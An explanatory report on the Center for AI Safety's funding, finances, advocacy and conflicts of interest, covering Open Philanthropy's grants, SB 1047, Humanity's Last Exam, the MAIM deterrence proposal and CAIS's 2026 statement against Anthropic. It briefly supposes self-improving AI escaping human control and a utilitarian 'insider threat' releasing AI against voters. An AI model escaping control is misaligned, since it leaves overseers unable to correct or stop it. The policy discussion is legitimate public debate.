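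In a critical October 2023 article, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through a nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. The article presented the extinction statement as part of the same network and mentioned the CAIS grant.

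Politico also described close ties between Open Philanthropy and the AI companies. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI policy grantmaking, sat on Anthropic's board, and Karnofsky was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who also signed the statement. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, worried that experts funded by Open Philanthropy would push for government licensing of advanced AI, which could lock in the lead of companies like these.

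Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, denied that money motivated the group, its funders or its grantees. He argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden rich companies and spare smaller ones, a claim many experts disputed. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic back into philanthropy. That pledge addresses the charge of personal profit, but one donor can still have too much influence over a debate without profiting from it.

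In his March 2024 review, Berger welcomed scrutiny of Open Philanthropy's influence, said the organization wanted more funders to enter the field, and stressed that its grantees "disagree profoundly amongst themselves" about catastrophic risks. For example, it had funded one group that found language models could help people with little training develop new pathogens, and another that found current models did not increase the risk of a biological attack.

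The two groups did disagree, but both were studying a catastrophic risk. The critics complained that Open Philanthropy's money determined which questions got asked, and most of Berger's examples do not address that complaint. His point about attracting other funders is more relevant, because a single donor has less influence in a field with many.

There is no public evidence that Open Philanthropy commissioned the statement, helped write it or recruited signatories. But CAIS could have been more open about the connection. Its press release does not name its funders. Moskovitz's foundation was paying for much of CAIS's work, but the later list of signatories identifies him only as "Co-founder and CEO, Asana," his software company.

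## How the funding ended and what CAIS has done since

Open Philanthropy ended its support for CAIS in October 2023 with an exit grant of $1,866,559, five months after the extinction statement made CAIS famous.

### The exit grant

Open Philanthropy gave no reason for ending its support, and the exit grant looks small for what was meant to be a year of operating support. CAIS spent $8.1 million in 2023, and at that rate the grant would have lasted less than three months, or about four excluding spending on the compute cluster. Open Philanthropy may have meant to cover only its own share of a year's costs, or a year's costs for a much smaller CAIS.

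Open Philanthropy probably made the decision before Politico published its critical article on the funder's influence in Washington that same month, since the formal approval stage alone takes about a month. So the funder probably wasn't distancing itself from CAIS because of the article. Berger was also still publicly defending the funder's AI work the following March.

Another possible reason is that Hendrycks became a safety adviser to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in the summer of 2023. Open Philanthropy may have disliked a grantee's leader working with an AI developer, though its own ties to Anthropic would have made that an awkward objection. Or it may have concluded that CAIS could now raise money elsewhere, which would fit Berger's wish for more funders in the field and explain why Open Philanthropy paid for a transition. It could also have decided that further grants to CAIS didn't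 meet the stricter standard it adopted after FTX collapsed, without thinking that the earlier ones had failed. Nothing in the writeup makes one of these explanations more likely than the others.

### Who replaced the money

CAIS reported revenue of $16.1 million in 2023 and $10.2 million in 2024 on its tax returns. If it recorded all four Open Philanthropy grants in 2023, they made up about 78 percent of that year's revenue, and other sources provided $3.6 million. Assuming Open Philanthropy made no further award, other sources provided at least $8.4 million in 2024. Even if CAIS counted the exit grant in 2024 instead of 2023, its income from other sources grew by about half.

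Impala lists the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and the National Philanthropic Trust as major funders, and reports that no funder supplied half or more of CAIS's revenue. Both organizations manage donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts whose owners recommend where the money goes, so it is hard to tell from their names who chose to support CAIS. Open Philanthropy has made grants through a fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, so some of the apparently new money could have come from Open Philanthropy, although there is no sign that it did.

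CAIS also cut its spending, to $7.2 million in 2024. It had $12.6 million in assets that year, according to Lucido, a database of nonprofit finances, and about $11.6 million after debts. The net amount would cover roughly 19 months of spending at the 2024 rate, a comfortable reserve for a nonprofit that had lost its main funder a year earlier.

These figures are not quite consistent, however. CAIS began 2023 with net assets of $5.8 million. Adding surpluses of about $8 million for 2023 and $3 million for 2024 gives $16.8 million, which is $5.2 million more than it had at the end of 2024. CAIS may have returned money to the FTX estate and recorded the repayment separately from its ordinary expenses. It may also have written off a promised donation, or one of the published figures may be wrong. If the gap was an FTX repayment, the November 2022 grant replaced almost exactly the amount repaid.

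### A vetoed bill, an exam and a strategy

After the exit grant, CAIS did some of its most visible work through a sister organization, the CAIS Action Fund, which promotes AI policy at the state and federal levels. Siviq, another nonprofit database, lists the fund as a 501(c)(4), a nonprofit that can lobby without the limits US law places on charities.

In 2024 the fund co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill by state senator Scott Wiener. A sponsor in California is an outside group that helps develop a bill and campaigns for it. SB 1047 would have covered AI models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Their developers would have had to write and follow safety plans, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer whose violations led to catastrophic harm,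 such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

The legislature passed the fund's bill, SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. Newsom objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, a lighter bill by Wiener that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. The fight over SB 1047 probably helped make SB 53 possible.

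CAIS had a clearer success with Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning that it built with the data company Scale AI. Hendrycks has said the idea came from a conversation with Musk, who thought existing tests were too easy. CAIS and Scale AI collected questions from specialists around the world and rejected those that leading models could already answer, which partly explains the low early scores. The benchmark's paper, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025), gave the best model's score as 8 percent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2 percent for its Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The newer model could use tools, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but tools alone can't account for a gap that large. AI companies now routinely report their results on the test, which gives CAIS influence in the field even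 among people who disagree with it about extinction.

In March 2025 Hendrycks published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI. They proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one country tried to dominate the world by building AI far more capable than people, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, by striking its data centers. Knowing this, each country would hold back. The paper's main effect was to give security experts a specific doctrine to debate. MAIM requires rivals to notice a dangerous project in time and roughly agree on what counts as one, which is much harder with software than with missile silos.

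The three authors also rejected a voluntary moratorium on AI development, though Hendrycks was calling for a pause twenty months later. They argued that countries would want the capabilities a moratorium prohibited and that nobody could verify compliance.

### Hendrycks against the AI companies

In *Suicidal Compassion*, published in AI Frontiers in September 2026, Hendrycks attacked the moral philosophy of people who work at AI companies. His target was total utilitarianism, the view that the right action is whichever produces the most total wellbeing across all sentient beings, regardless of species. If AI systems turned out to be sentient and could feel more pleasure than people using the same resources, a consistent utilitarian would give them the resources, in the extreme case leaving nothing for humans.

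Hendrycks took one example from the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, who discussed a compromise that would leave humanity 0.01 percent of all resources and give AI systems the rest. Hendrycks argued that people who hold such views could be dangerous even if they don't want extinction, because they might accept a higher risk of it for the sake of a happier universe. For instance, they might release AI systems that share their values after voters had chosen to keep humans in charge. The essay calls this an "insider threat" and suggests that the US government may eventually need to block utilitarian influence inside AI companies.

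The philosophical argument is stronger than the evidence that it applies to real employees. Hendrycks relied on an estimate from one person, the Berkeley researcher Andrew Critch, that about 10 percent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AI would be morally superior. In the essay, he also listed people with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, but he conceded that perhaps none of them would endorse extinction. Even a strict utilitarian has reason to fear an AI system that escapes control, because it might not care about anyone's happiness, including its own. A government that screened engineers for their moral views would also be dangerous.

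The people Hendrycks named included Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's co-founder, who now works at Anthropic. The essay describes Karnofsky as a co-founder of "the two most central EA organizations" without mentioning that one of them had been CAIS's largest known funder.

On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, CAIS criticized the company directly in *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company." The signatories include the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow. David Krueger and Bill McKibben, who had signed the extinction statement in 2023, also signed this one, as did Guillaume Verdon, a leader of the movement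 to build AI as fast as possible. Hendrycks had criticized Verdon in the September essay for being willing to see AI replace humanity.

Hiscott and Hendrycks wrote in *AISN #86* (2026) that CAIS had led the statement and that more than 1,000 people had signed it within a week. CAIS's press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), said only that CAIS had "joined" a coalition in signing it.

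According to Constantin (2026), CAIS made three charges against Anthropic in *Not a safe AI company*: that it warned about AI that improves itself but promoted it to investors as a core advantage, that in February 2026 it dropped commitments to pause on its own if its models became too dangerous, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. The last charge is partly fair, because Anthropic did weaken SB 1047. In July 2024 it asked legislators to remove provisions allowing enforcement before any harm had occurred, among other changes. After they amended the bill, Dario Amodei wrote to Newsom that its benefits likely outweighed its costs. This qualified support was more than most of Anthropic's competitors gave.

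The statement's preamble justifies singling out Anthropic by saying that only Anthropic presents itself as an AI safety company. That is a good reason to hold Anthropic to its own promises, but it doesn't show that Anthropic is more dangerous than its rivals, which the preamble accuses of running the same race.

The same day, at the New York Times' DealBook Summit, Hendrycks called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs. Constantin reported in *DealBook AGI panel* (2026) that the proposal exempted narrow systems, such as voice models and AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. Companies could keep selling access to their existing models and would use the pause to make them more secure. Hendrycks said that he had once preferred narrow technical rules but that companies had blocked them for years, so "a more blunt intervention" was now necessary.

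Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, replied on the panel that enforcing a ban on AI training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state." This objection is weaker against the pause Hendrycks described than against a general ban, because the largest training runs need huge data centers, which are few and hard to hide. But if better methods let developers train equally capable models with less computing power, an indefinite pause would have to cover more computers over time, and Hodak's objection would become stronger. It would also still be difficult to verify that other countries complied, as Hendrycks had pointed out in 2025.

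The pause was also a change of approach for CAIS. CAIS had kept policy out of the extinction statement to win signatures from people like Amodei. By late 2026 Hendrycks was no longer trying to keep AI executives on his side.

### Conflicts of interest

For most of this period, Hendrycks also advised AI companies. He told Time magazine in 2023 that this began when he emailed Igor Babuschkin, a senior xAI employee, to ask how the company would approach safety, and the conversation turned into recruitment. Hendrycks expected Musk's wealth to make xAI a leading developer whether or not he advised it, and preferred to help make its systems safer. He still believed that competition between companies was the largest source of risk, and said Musk had agreed that "we should not try to win the extinction race."

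Hendrycks advised xAI for a symbolic salary of one dollar and held no equity in the company. He later advised Scale AI on similar terms. *The Prophet from Missouri* (2025), a critical profile on a personal website, relays the complaint that a supposedly neutral safety researcher should not be a "paid advisor" to an AI company. "Paid" is misleading given those terms, which remove most of the financial motive, but an adviser can still become loyal to a company or lend it an unearned reputation for safety.

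According to the profile, critics also cite $6.6 million that CAIS received from effective altruist organizations, and argue that Hendrycks's warnings help a few large companies by justifying rules that newcomers can't afford to follow. The funding figure is too low, since Open Philanthropy alone awarded CAIS almost twice as much. The argument about newcomers fits SB 1047 poorly, because nearly every startup would have been exempt under its $100 million threshold, and several of the large companies that the bill would have covered opposed it.

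The bill did create a more concrete conflict. Hendrycks had co-founded Gray Swan, which tests the security of AI systems, and SB 1047's requirement for outside audits could have brought it customers. When critics pointed this out in July 2024, he announced that he would give up his stake to show that money was not his motive. This was the right response, but doing it before the Action Fund sponsored the bill would have been better.

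Michael Barbaro, who moderated the DealBook panel, said there that Hendrycks had been a safety adviser to several AI companies until hours earlier. If so, Hendrycks gave up the roles on the day CAIS published its attack on Anthropic, and he was probably still advising some of Anthropic's competitors while CAIS organized it. Babuschkin, who had helped bring Hendrycks to xAI, was among the signatories. None of this makes the charges against Anthropic false, and most can be checked against the company's own policies. But Hendrycks is listed among the signatories only as executive director of CAIS, and readers had reason to want his advisory roles mentioned there too.

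### Independence from the former funder

At least since the funding ended, CAIS has worked against Anthropic's interests, whereas critics of Open Philanthropy had worried that its grantees would promote them. Its campaign could also cost it donations. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, and some of that money will probably go to AI safety organizations, but CAIS is unlikely to receive much of it.

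It is harder to say whether CAIS was equally free while Open Philanthropy was funding it. CAIS published nothing comparable about Anthropic in 2023, but the company was much smaller then and had not yet dropped its commitments to pause, so there was less to criticize. The MisAnthropic Statement came three years after the exit grant, and CAIS would probably have spoken up sooner if it had been waiting only for the grants to end.

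CAIS has also formed new ties. Schmidt co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, and new outside users of the compute cluster need a Schmidt Sciences grant. Scale AI helped build CAIS's best-known benchmark while Hendrycks was close to Scale's chief executive. Much of CAIS's other income comes through donor-advised funds that don't reveal who gave it. Open Philanthropy explained its grants only briefly, but it did list them publicly with a name, a date and an amount.
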